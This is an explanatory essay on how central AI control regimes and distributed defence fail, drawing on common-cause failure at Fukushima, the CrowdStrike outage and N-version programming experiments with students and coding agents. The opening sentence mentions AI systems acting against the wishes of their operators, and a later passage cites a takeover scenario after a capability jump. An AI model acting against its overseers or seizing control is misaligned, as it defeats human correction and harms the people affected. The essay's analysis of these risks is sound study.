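# Correlated and independent failure in central AI control and distributed defence

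## Central control, distributed defence and the ways each can fail

Advanced AI systems can find flaws in software, might help someone build a biological weapon, and sometimes act against the wishes of the people running them. Proposals for guarding against these dangers fall roughly into two groups. In a *central control regime*, one authority or a few gatekeepers decide who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. In *distributed defence*, many separate parties each protect their own systems or populations, without all depending on any single body.

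The choice between central control and distributed defence is partly political, since it depends on whom one trusts with power. It also depends on how reliable each arrangement is, in the engineering sense. An arrangement's *failure profile* describes how often it fails, how much harm each failure does, and whether anyone can undo it.

### A licensing office and thousands of IT departments

A bill before the US Congress in late 2026 is a fairly complete example of central control. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and AI laboratories would need its permission to work on "advanced" AI. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the department's secretary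 would decide what counts as advanced, could move the threshold as the technology changes, and would have complete access to the laboratories' data centres and other infrastructure. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison. One office would decide for the whole country whether a company could go ahead with a large training run (the long computation that produces a new model).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a milder form of central control. The draft bill would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block models it judged unsafe. It would also override state AI laws, leaving fewer other regulators who might catch a federal mistake.

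AI companies could also act as the gatekeepers. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead of the rest, pause together just before their systems become truly dangerous, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who created the Ethereum blockchain, rejects the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the rival idea that worried employees should quit and warn the public. Buterin thinks plan C amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist case for winning the AI race, since both assume that "we" are the good guys and must get there first. He says he has only medium confidence in this view.

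Nobody runs distributed defence as a whole. Thousands of organisations, such as hospitals, banks and water companies, each patch their own software, filter their own email and watch their own networks for intruders. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, explains why much of the protection has to happen within these organisations. If an attacker uses an AI model to write a phishing email, one that tricks an employee into giving up a password, the model receives only a request for a persuasive message, which could just as well be marketing. The message becomes harmful when the attacker combines it with stolen passwords and a list of targets, and the model has no information about any of that. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

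The essay also distinguishes the two arrangements by who controls an AI system. This could be governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy the system, or end users. Central control gives that role to those as high on the list as possible, while distributed defence usually gives it to those as low as possible.

### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known case for distributed defence is Buterin's (2023) *My techno-optimism*, which coined the term "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. The essay answered a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that favoured faster technology more or less across the board. Buterin agreed that delay does harm but held that direction matters as well as speed. He also informally polled his followers on whether, if a technology were too dangerous to set free, they would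 rather see one party monopolise it or everyone wait ten years. Large majorities chose the wait on three platforms and for three different candidate monopolists. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that distrust of a central holder can outweigh impatience even among people who like technology.

Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), defines the programme more tightly as building technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence without giving central authorities more power. Buterin argues for each part by describing what happens without it. Decentralised acceleration without defence leaves a world where attack is easy, which ends in catastrophe or in a "protector" who takes over permanently. Defensive acceleration without decentralisation faces the problem that "the center is often itself the source of risk". Decentralised defence without acceleration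 is unstable, because whoever cheats and advances anyway gets ahead.

His example is a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect the new virus, instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks, and air filters already in place slow the spread. About 60% of people follow the basic protocol (wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying home after a positive test), which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. People still catch the disease and many individual defences fail, but no failure causes the others to fail.

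### The claim

Defenders of d/acc and many of their critics share a rough picture of how the two arrangements go wrong. Put sharply enough for evidence to count against it, the picture is this:

1. A central control regime fails rarely, but its failure is total and permanent.
2. Distributed defence fails often, but each failure stays within bounds, unless the defenders share a hidden weakness that makes them fail together.

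In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that putting all the power into one organisation to keep AI safe would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". The reasoning is that a body strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also stop anyone from correcting it.

His examples of central failure are weaker than that. Most come from Covid: the World Health Organization's years-long delay in acknowledging that the virus travels through the air, the political backlash against vaccine mandates, and the possibility, still disputed, that government-funded research started the pandemic. If he is right, these were serious errors, but people outside the centre could see them and argue against them. The errors were not total or, as far as anyone can tell, permanent. They also look more like the ordinary mistakes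 of large institutions than like rare events. But the WHO could not license or forbid research, so its record may be a poor guide to a regime that could.

Buterin himself raised a weak point in the second half in the same interview. Defenders can limit failures only while their tools roughly match the attackers'. If AI progress comes as a *capability jump*, a sudden rise in what AI can do that outpaces defenders, whoever makes the jump first could use it to find the next one, and then "take over everything". He doubted that competitors in such an unpredictable race would stay close to each other.

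### Independence, correlation and common cause

The reliability of distributed defence depends mostly on whether the defenders fail independently. Two failures are *independent* when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If ten defenders each have a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail that year is 10<sup>-10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that one fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1.

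Failures are *correlated* when they occur together more often than independence predicts. The correlation can come from a *common cause*, such as a flood, a design error or a supplier that all ten defenders use, or from contagion, where the first victim infects the second. Even a small share of common-cause failures can greatly raise the chance that all the defenders fail together. If each defender fails with probability 0.1, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables all ten (engineers call this share the beta factor), the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.01. It would be 0.1 if their failures were fully correlated and 10^-10 if they were independent.

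On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike became a common cause of failure for separate organisations defending separate networks, because they all ran its protective software. The update made the software look for a 21st input when only 20 existed, which crashed customers' Windows computers. It was live for 78 minutes, going by the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and hit some 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts at under 1% of all Windows machines. Even so, television stations went off air, air travel suffered and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists several remedies, including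 releasing updates in stages, which would have confined the damage.

### One thing guarded ten times, or ten things guarded once

People often quote appealing figures like one in ten billion without asking whether all ten defenders must fail before anyone is harmed.

Some defences are *layers* guarding one thing, and an attacker has to get through all of them. A power station's control system, for example, may sit behind a firewall, a password, an intrusion alarm, a human operator and several further safeguards. If the layers' failures are perfectly correlated instead of independent, the chance of harm can be a billion times higher.

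Ten hospitals guarding ten sets of patient records are *parallel defenders*, because each failure does its own harm whether or not the others hold. On average one hospital a year suffers a breach, whether failures are independent or perfectly correlated, but correlation changes how the breaches cluster. If failures are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one breach in a year, but five or more happen in the same year only about once in 600 years. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten hospitals are breached together in an average of one year in ten, and none are breached in the other years. The correlated breaches probably do more harm in total, because a hospital that has lost its systems can send patients to a neighbour only if the neighbour is still working. If harms simply added up, the expected total over a century would be the same in both cases.

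In one variant of parallel defence, a single failure harms everybody. Suppose ten laboratories each hold a copy of the same dangerous model, and a thief needs only one. If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of a theft in a year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 65%. With a single holder who guards the model no better, the chance is 10%. This is the best argument for having few gatekeepers, and its strength depends on whether a leak can be contained.

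In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter supporting open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run (Microsoft, 2026). By the time *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarised the letter, 235 companies had signed it. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still favour openness, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that a few closed models create single points of failure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter with a warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but added that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. The letter's case is strongest where defenders working in parallel can each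 limit their own losses, while Amodei's is strongest where one misused copy could hurt people who had no say in its release.

### Average harm, worst-case harm and harm that stays

*Expected harm* is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *Tail harm* is the average harm in the worst small share of outcomes, here the worst 1%. In the hospital example, the expected number of breaches is one a year with or without correlation, but the average in the worst 1% of years is about four for independent hospitals and ten for perfectly correlated ones.

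An *irreversible failure* is one after which the earlier state, or the ability to correct course, cannot be regained. The CrowdStrike outage was sudden and very wide, yet by 29 July about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again. Leaked model weights may have no dramatic effect on the first day but still be impossible to recall. Breadth and permanence are therefore separate properties, and the claim about central control includes both.

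The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay objects to this whole style of reasoning, arguing that estimates of AI catastrophe lack both a suitable class of past events and a precise model, and that forecasters' numbers differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust any figure for the yearly chance of disaster, but it is a weaker objection to comparisons of structure. Whether each hospital's chance of failure is 0.1 or 0.001, correlation leaves the average number of breaches unchanged and makes breaches at many hospitals at once more likely.

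### Mixtures

Few real proposals rely purely on central control or purely on distributed defence. Even Buterin, the leading advocate of decentralisation, includes a central switch in his emergency plan for d/acc. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who doubted there would be time to build all of d/acc's defences before superintelligence arrived. His 2025 essay answers with two stopgaps. The first is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe. This would use the courts to support distributed defence, by giving everyone a reason to secure their own machines. The second, for use only if liability proved too weak, is the central switch, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies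 all signed a fresh authorisation every week. A signature would cover either every chip or none, so no one could exempt a favoured user. Buterin regards both measures as temporary because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

An arrangement can combine central control and distributed defence. A country with a Department of Artificial Intelligence would still need its hospitals to patch their software, and CrowdStrike's customers had in effect installed a small central authority inside a distributed defence. So it makes more sense to look for any part of an arrangement on which everything else depends than to classify the arrangement as central or distributed.

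This section tests the claim against nine cases, ranging from the backup generators at Fukushima to a proposed global halt on superintelligence. Each was chosen because it bears on one part of the claim and has a detailed public record or, for the halt, a detailed proposal. Most are known because something went wrong, so they help show how arrangements fail but are poor evidence of how often they do.

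## Backup generators at Fukushima: how redundant systems fail together

Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, with two for each unit and a third for Unit 6. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the systems that remove that heat need electricity. The generators were meant to supply it if the outside power lines failed. On 11 March 2011, one of Unit 4's generators was out of service for maintenance, which left 12.

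A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 and knocked out all six power lines to the site, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a reconstruction that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2015. The generators started automatically and restored power to every unit. The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27, and the sea walls held it back. The second came about ten minutes later and ran up to a height of 14–15 metres, above the 5.5 metres that the walls' designers had allowed for.

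Eleven of the 12 running generators stopped supplying power, though not all for the same reason. Ten of the site's 13 relied on seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied it. Some of these generators also flooded, including both of Unit 1's, which were in a basement. The other three, at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled and could run without the pumps. Those at Units 2 and 4 were on the ground floor of another building and seem to have stayed dry. But their switchgear, the panels that connect a generator to the equipment it powers, was in that building's basement and flooded, so neither generator could deliver power.

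The water did not reach Unit 6's air-cooled generator, which stood in a separate building on higher ground. Its connections also stayed intact, so it kept powering the unit's safety systems.

The other five units had lost all alternating current. Their blackout procedures covered eight hours, but this blackout lasted more than nine days at Units 1 and 2 and more than 14 at Units 3 and 4. At Units 1, 2 and 4 the flood also disabled the batteries, so the operators lost their gauges, and they had no instructions for that situation. Before crews could restore power, the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, causing harm that restoring power could not undo. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 km, and four years later many people still could not return freely.

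Unit 5 avoided a meltdown because workers were able to connect it to the surviving generator at Unit 6. They did this some 16 hours into the blackout, using one of the links the plant's owner had installed about a decade earlier to let neighbouring units share emergency power. Unit 5 could go that long without power because it was already shut down for inspection and its fuel was giving off relatively little heat. The links ran only between pairs of units (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6), and in the first two pairs neither unit had any power to share. Links of this kind give little protection against an event that disables both units in a pair.

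### Root cause and coupling factor

Engineers explain a common-cause failure by its *root cause*, the reason a component failed, and its *coupling factor*, the condition that let the same cause reach other components. At Fukushima the root cause was seawater, and the coupling factors were the low position of much of the equipment and a shared dependence on pumps at the shoreline.

The usual coupling factors are shared location, design and maintenance. A technician who misreads a manual will probably repeat the mistake on the next machine. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore advises looking for groups of components that are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because these have a high potential to fail together.

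The distinction is useful because the coupling factor is often the only part anyone can change. A plant's owner who can't prevent a tsunami can still move a switchboard upstairs.

A coupling factor can also link one layer of protection to the next. Fukushima had power lines, backup generators in case the lines failed, and batteries in case the generators failed. Multiplying the chance of losing the lines by the chance of losing the generators would have underestimated the risk of losing both, because an offshore earthquake can break the lines and cause a tsunami that floods the generators.

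### Why extra copies stop helping

The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to put common causes into a calculation. It splits each component's failures into the common-cause share, the beta factor β, and a remainder that strikes each component independently. If each of *n* components fails with probability *Q* when someone calls on it, the chance that all of them fail is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)<sup>n</sup>

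The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure. The second is the chance that all *n* components fail independently, and only this term shrinks as *n* grows.

Suppose each generator fails to start one time in a hundred (Q = 0.01), and 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables every generator (β = 0.05). The probability that all the generators fail from a common cause is then βQ = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000, however many generators the plant has.

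| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 5.0 in 10,000 |

A second generator is well worth buying. A third lowers the risk that all the generators fail by less than one part in 10,000, and the next seven lower it by almost nothing. Adding generators cannot bring that risk below the chance that a common cause disables them all.

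Spending money on lowering β reduces the risk more than buying extra generators. If the plant keeps two generators and halves β to 0.025, the chance of losing both falls to about 3.5 in 10,000, which is lower than the chance of losing all ten generators at the original β. Making each machine more reliable also lowers the floor, provided β stays the same.

The formula gives the chance of harm when defences are layered, and the chance that all defenders fail at once when they work in parallel, as the ten hospitals do. Adding more hospitals does not reduce that chance much either, and it increases the number of victims when they all fail.

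### Estimates from American diesels

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every generator, which is often too crude. At Fukushima, one generator of 12 survived, and it saved two reactors. The *alpha-factor model* allows for partial failures. For a group of four generators, it uses four numbers: α<sub>1</sub> is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly one generator, α<sub>2</sub> the fraction that disable exactly two, and so on up to α<sub>4</sub>. They add up to 1, and engineers estimate them by counting past events. The extra detail matters when, say, a plant needs two of its four generators and so can lose two safely but not three.

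In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026) estimates how often pairs of diesel generators at US nuclear plants fail together. Both generators were out of action in 0.87% of failures to start, 0.32% of failures to take up the load and 0.91% of failures to keep running. Because the generators in each pair are tested in turn, these percentages can be used as β, and they are much lower than the 5% in the example above.

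Even so, common causes account for most double failures. Degonish takes 2.2 in 1,000 as a representative chance that one generator fails to start. If failures were independent, two generators would both fail about once in 200,000 attempts. With 0.87% of failures shared, both fail about once in 40,000 attempts, and roughly four in five of those double failures have a common cause.

These percentages are based on little evidence. The figure for failures to start comes from one recorded double failure and about 145 single ones, which alone would give 0.68%. Degonish follows standard practice by combining this with a starting estimate of about 2%, which is drawn from many kinds of equipment and given the same weight as about 23 recorded failures. The result is 0.87%, but one more recorded double failure would have raised it to about 1.5%.

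The answer also depends on how the plants tested their generators. A fault that disables both generators shows up once if the crew tests them on the same day, but has two chances to show up if the crew tests them in turn, so the same number of recorded events implies a different underlying risk. Degonish's figure for failures to start ranges from 0.57% to 1.45%, depending on the testing pattern assumed for the data and for the model.

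Common-cause failures at US nuclear plants have become rarer, which is good for safety but leaves less new data to settle this. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause events of all kinds in the five years from 1997 to 2001, and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Events that disabled a whole group of components fell from 25 to 2. The paper also finds that generators have historically shared fewer failures than the average for all equipment, so a starting estimate specific to generators would probably lower Degonish's percentages.

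### Separation, diversity and staggered testing

Separation means putting redundant equipment in different buildings, at different heights and on different cable routes, so that no single event can reach all of it. This requires more land and construction, and it gives the owner more places to inspect and guard. Reducing one hazard can also increase another, since a heavy machine on an upper floor is safer from water but shakes harder in an earthquake.

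Diversity means using copies that differ, for example in their manufacturer or their cooling. The owner needs two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, and gains experience with each type more slowly, so faults peculiar to one type may take longer to find. Differently designed components can still fail together. Three of Fukushima's generators were air-cooled, which protected them from the loss of the seawater pumps. That protection did not help at Units 2 and 4, because the diversity ended at the generator and everything downstream of it was in a basement like the rest. Only Unit 6 had diversity and separation along the whole route from engine to pump.

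Staggered testing, in which crews test the copies in turn, shortens the time a shared fault can stay hidden. Suppose a crew tests each of two generators monthly, and a fault that disables both appears at a random moment. If the crew tests both on the same day, the fault goes undiscovered for half a month on average. If the tests alternate every two weeks, and the crew checks the other machine immediately after any failure, the average is one week. Nuclear plants in the US work roughly like this. After one diesel fails, their operating rules require follow-up on the other within 24 hours, as Degonish notes. Staggering adds no routine tests, so it is the cheapest of the remedies, though the crew has to turn out twice as often. It also makes a technician less likely to repeat one mistake on both machines in a single afternoon.

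Passing a test shows only that a system can handle the conditions tested. Fukushima's generators started when the grid failed, which is the most realistic test of a backup generator, but water disabled them less than an hour later.

### What the records leave out

Analysts estimate β and the alpha factors from past events, so the estimates leave out causes that have not yet produced a failure. Degonish's figures for diesel generators rest on six common-cause events. The recorded causes are faulty parts in two events, and a design error, a manufacturing error, poor maintenance and an inadequate procedure in the other four. They do not include water or any other environmental cause.

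Failures with environmental causes spread most readily. Ma and colleagues sorted failures by cause and found that when a motor-driven pump failed to start, a second pump also failed in about 1.1% of cases overall, but in 3.5% of cases with an environmental cause. A record without environmental failures is therefore likely to understate how widely the next one would spread.

The omission of floods is partly deliberate. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's analysts, leaves earthquakes, external floods and high winds to a separate volume so that analysts can model each one individually. β was therefore never meant to cover a tsunami. This approach is sensible, but it means that protection depends on someone anticipating each hazard and judging its size correctly. Fukushima had walls against tsunamis, but the wave was more than twice as high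 as the walls' designers had assumed.

The American records also lack good figures for failures that spread from one reactor unit to the next, because analysts collect common-cause events for each unit separately. According to Ma and colleagues, there is concern that using the single-unit figures for whole sites would be too pessimistic, since the coupling between units is probably weaker in most cases. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the records for the NRC, plans a limited study. Weaker coupling is a reasonable assumption for failures caused by worn parts or bad manuals, but at Fukushima the sea reached the emergency power systems of five units within a few minutes.

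### An attacker looks for the shared cause

Unlike a flood, a human attacker can study the plans first to find out where the switchgear is. This is a deeper problem for failure statistics than missing data.

Suppose ten organisations run the same program, and one rare input would crash it. If that input occurs by accident once in a thousand years, accident records will show no sign of the flaw, and a β based on them will be close to zero. That estimate is right for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker who discovers the flaw can send the input to all ten organisations at once. The chance of a joint failure is then the chance that somebody finds the flaw and wants to use it, however rarely the input occurs naturally. Adding more organisations with the same program gives no protection and may make matters worse, because attackers have more reason to search for a flaw shared by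 a hundred organisations than for one shared by ten.

Attacks can be counted, as accidents can, and the statistics are useful over short periods, when the attackers and their tools stay much the same. But they measure what attackers have so far been able and willing to do as well as how weak the defences are, so an easier way of finding flaws would suddenly make them out of date. Searching for a shared flaw takes time and skill, and many criminals settle for whichever target is easiest, which produces scattered failures that look fairly independent.

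When defending against a capable attacker, it is probably more useful to know how many systems a single flaw could reach than how often shared failures have happened. Defenders can work this out by tracing suppliers, software and credentials, even for a defence that has never failed. Separation and diversity still help, because they force the attacker to find several flaws instead of one. Staggered testing helps less, because an attacker can keep a flaw secret and choose when to use it.

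### Backups inside a central regime

Common-cause failure is as much a problem for the safeguards inside a central control regime as it is for distributed defence. People tend to raise it as an objection to distributed defence, citing cases such as the CrowdStrike outage.

A licensing authority might require three checks before it approves a dangerous AI model, by its own evaluators, an outside auditor and a review panel. If each check misses a dangerous model one time in ten and the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on test results from the company that built the model, and errors in those results cause a fifth of each check's misses, the beta-factor formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.02. The authority would then approve about one dangerous model in 50, roughly 20 times as many as the system's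 designers expected, and adding a fourth reviewer who relied on the same results would barely lower that rate. Requiring three officials to consent has a similar weakness if one minister can dismiss them all.

Central control makes it easier to remove known coupling factors. One owner can order the switchgear moved out of the basement at every unit, and one authority can require its auditors to run their own tests. Separate defenders may not know that they share a supplier, and none of them is responsible for how many organisations depend on it. Fukushima had the advantage of central control, since one company ran all six units. But a central body's mistaken estimates become coupling factors for everything it controls. At Fukushima, the second wave was higher than the designs of all six units had allowed for.

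## Independently written programs: the experiment of 1986 and its repeat with AI in 2026

An inspector at Fukushima could have pointed to the shoreline pumps and basement switchgear that the generators shared. Programs that different people write separately may have no code in common. If they still fail together, defenders can have the same weakness even when they have different suppliers, buildings and code.

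*N-version programming*, a method dating from 1978, relies on separately written programs failing independently. Several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. All the versions run on each input and the system uses the majority's answer, so two correct versions outvote an incorrect third. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three versions fails on about three inputs in a million. Some enthusiasts concluded that the individual programs hardly needed to be good, and one suggestion was to order them by post from hobbyists.

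### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

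The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. On average, each program failed on about 702 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of the 27 programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

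About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round. More than one student forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. Recruiting students from two universities did not help, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both.

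Advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Students may make mistakes that professionals would avoid, but the original paper reports that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes. The paper limited its claims because the programs were short and all solved one problem. It concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, not that voting is useless.

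### Why separate work still fails together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a reason why independently written programs can fail together. It starts from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input, θ, is the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it.

Take two versions whose authors had no contact at all. On a particular input, knowing that one version failed says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ × θ = θ². Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, however, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and rearranging gives

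E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the average failure rate squared, which is the value expected if failures were independent. The second term is the amount added because some inputs are harder than others. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² of inputs, or 25 in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5², or 2,500 in a million, which is 100 times higher. If the first version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

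Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote of five versions reduces failures by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

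On inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, most versions are wrong and voting raises the failure rate. At 0.6, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and larger votes fail more often. The beta factor sets a similar floor for generators, but those failures come from a physical cause that every unit shares, whereas the program versions share only the problem they solve.

All these figures assume that inputs arrive at random. If an attacker sends only the hard ones, the two versions in the first example fail together on 25 per cent of inputs, up from 0.25 per cent.

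### Making the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes out of the same process. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose one team uses method A and the other method B, such as a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and the chance that both versions fail becomes

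E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This example again assumes that 1% of inputs are hard for each method. If the same 1% are hard for both, joint failures are 100 times as frequent as independence predicts, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they are 50 times as frequent. Joint failures match the independent prediction only when one in 100 of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, and with no overlap the two versions never fail together. Using different methods therefore helps as soon as the overlap shrinks, but nearly all of the overlap has to disappear before it is safe to estimate joint failures by multiplying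 the two failure rates.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubted that anyone could count on a negative covariance in practice. It had turned up in one comparison, which used data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors and which they called rather contrived. They also warned that if method B's programs fail often enough, a pair from A and B can do worse than two from A, even though A and B have quite different weak spots. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which are how people catch mistakes in the specification.

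Measuring the covariance, rather than guessing it, becomes impractical for very reliable systems. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, an engineer needs about 46,000 tests without a failure, and a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the highest levels of reliability.

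### The repeat with coding agents

Writing a program three times used to cost about three times as much, which kept the method to a few safety-critical industries. AI has made extra versions almost free. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test code on their own. The agents ran 23 models in total, and each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million inputs.

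The failures were again not independent. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115.36 expected if the failures were independent, a difference of 29.20 standard deviations.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
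| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three, if independent | about 1.5 | about 0.45 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three, observed | about 37 | 131 |

In the independent figures for the vote, three programs fail independently, each at the average rate *p*, so the probability that at least two fail together is about 3*p*². The observed figure for 1986 follows from Knight and Leveson's table of how many programs failed at once.

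Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios. Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, about a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 800-fold. The researchers still regard the result as good news for the method, with some justification, because voting also removed the worst outcomes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times.

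Those 419 inputs account for most of the disappointing result. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on all 419, an average of 157 failures per program across the 48. The other 230 per program were almost all failures that no other program shared, and most of them came from the one very bad program. Voting eliminated almost all the unshared failures but reduced the shared ones only from 157 to 131, or by about a sixth.

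Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning closely predicts how often a majority vote of three programs failed. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on an input, its difficulty θ is 0.375, and a vote of three gets it wrong with probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³, or about 0.32. Over 419 inputs, this predicts 133 failures, compared with the 131 observed. Adding programs to the vote would have reduced failures slowly, and votes of nine from the same pool would still have failed about 80 times on average. A vote of all 48 would have been right every time, because a majority of them, 27, never failed.

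Compared with what independence would predict, the students' programs of 1986 failed together more often than the AI programs of 2026, yet voting among three of them would still have made failures about nineteen times rarer. Most of the students' joint failures involved only two, three or four of the 27 programs, so a trio seldom contained two programs with the same fault. In 2026, more than a third of the programs shared a single mistake. The number of joint failures is therefore a poor guide to the value of redundancy unless we also know how many defenders each one disables.

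The mistake was in the geometry of two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will cover them. A few other faults came from a real ambiguity in the specification about which of two equivalent angles to compare when precision is limited. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who had written and debugged the same specification, thought it had caused none of their students' shared faults. The circle error looks more like a mistake on a hard part of the specification than a reasonable reading of an unclear part. A clearer specification would remove ambiguity but would not make the geometry easier.

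Using different agents did little to reduce shared failures. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Picking a Codex program would therefore have worked better than using the average trio, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

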